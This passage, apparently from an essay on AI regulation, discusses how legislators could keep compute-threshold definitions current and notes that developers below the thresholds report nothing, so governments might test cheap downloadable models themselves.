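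Any of these officials would also need to know what happens below the thresholds. Weil and colleagues recommended that legislators state the law's purpose, require periodic reviews, choose a capable body to update a definition, and give that body the information and expertise it needs. Developers above a threshold supply much of that information in their reports. Those below the compute thresholds don't have to supply any, so there will usually be better evidence for raising a threshold than for lowering it. A government could reduce this imbalance by testing some cheap models itself, starting with those that anyone can download.
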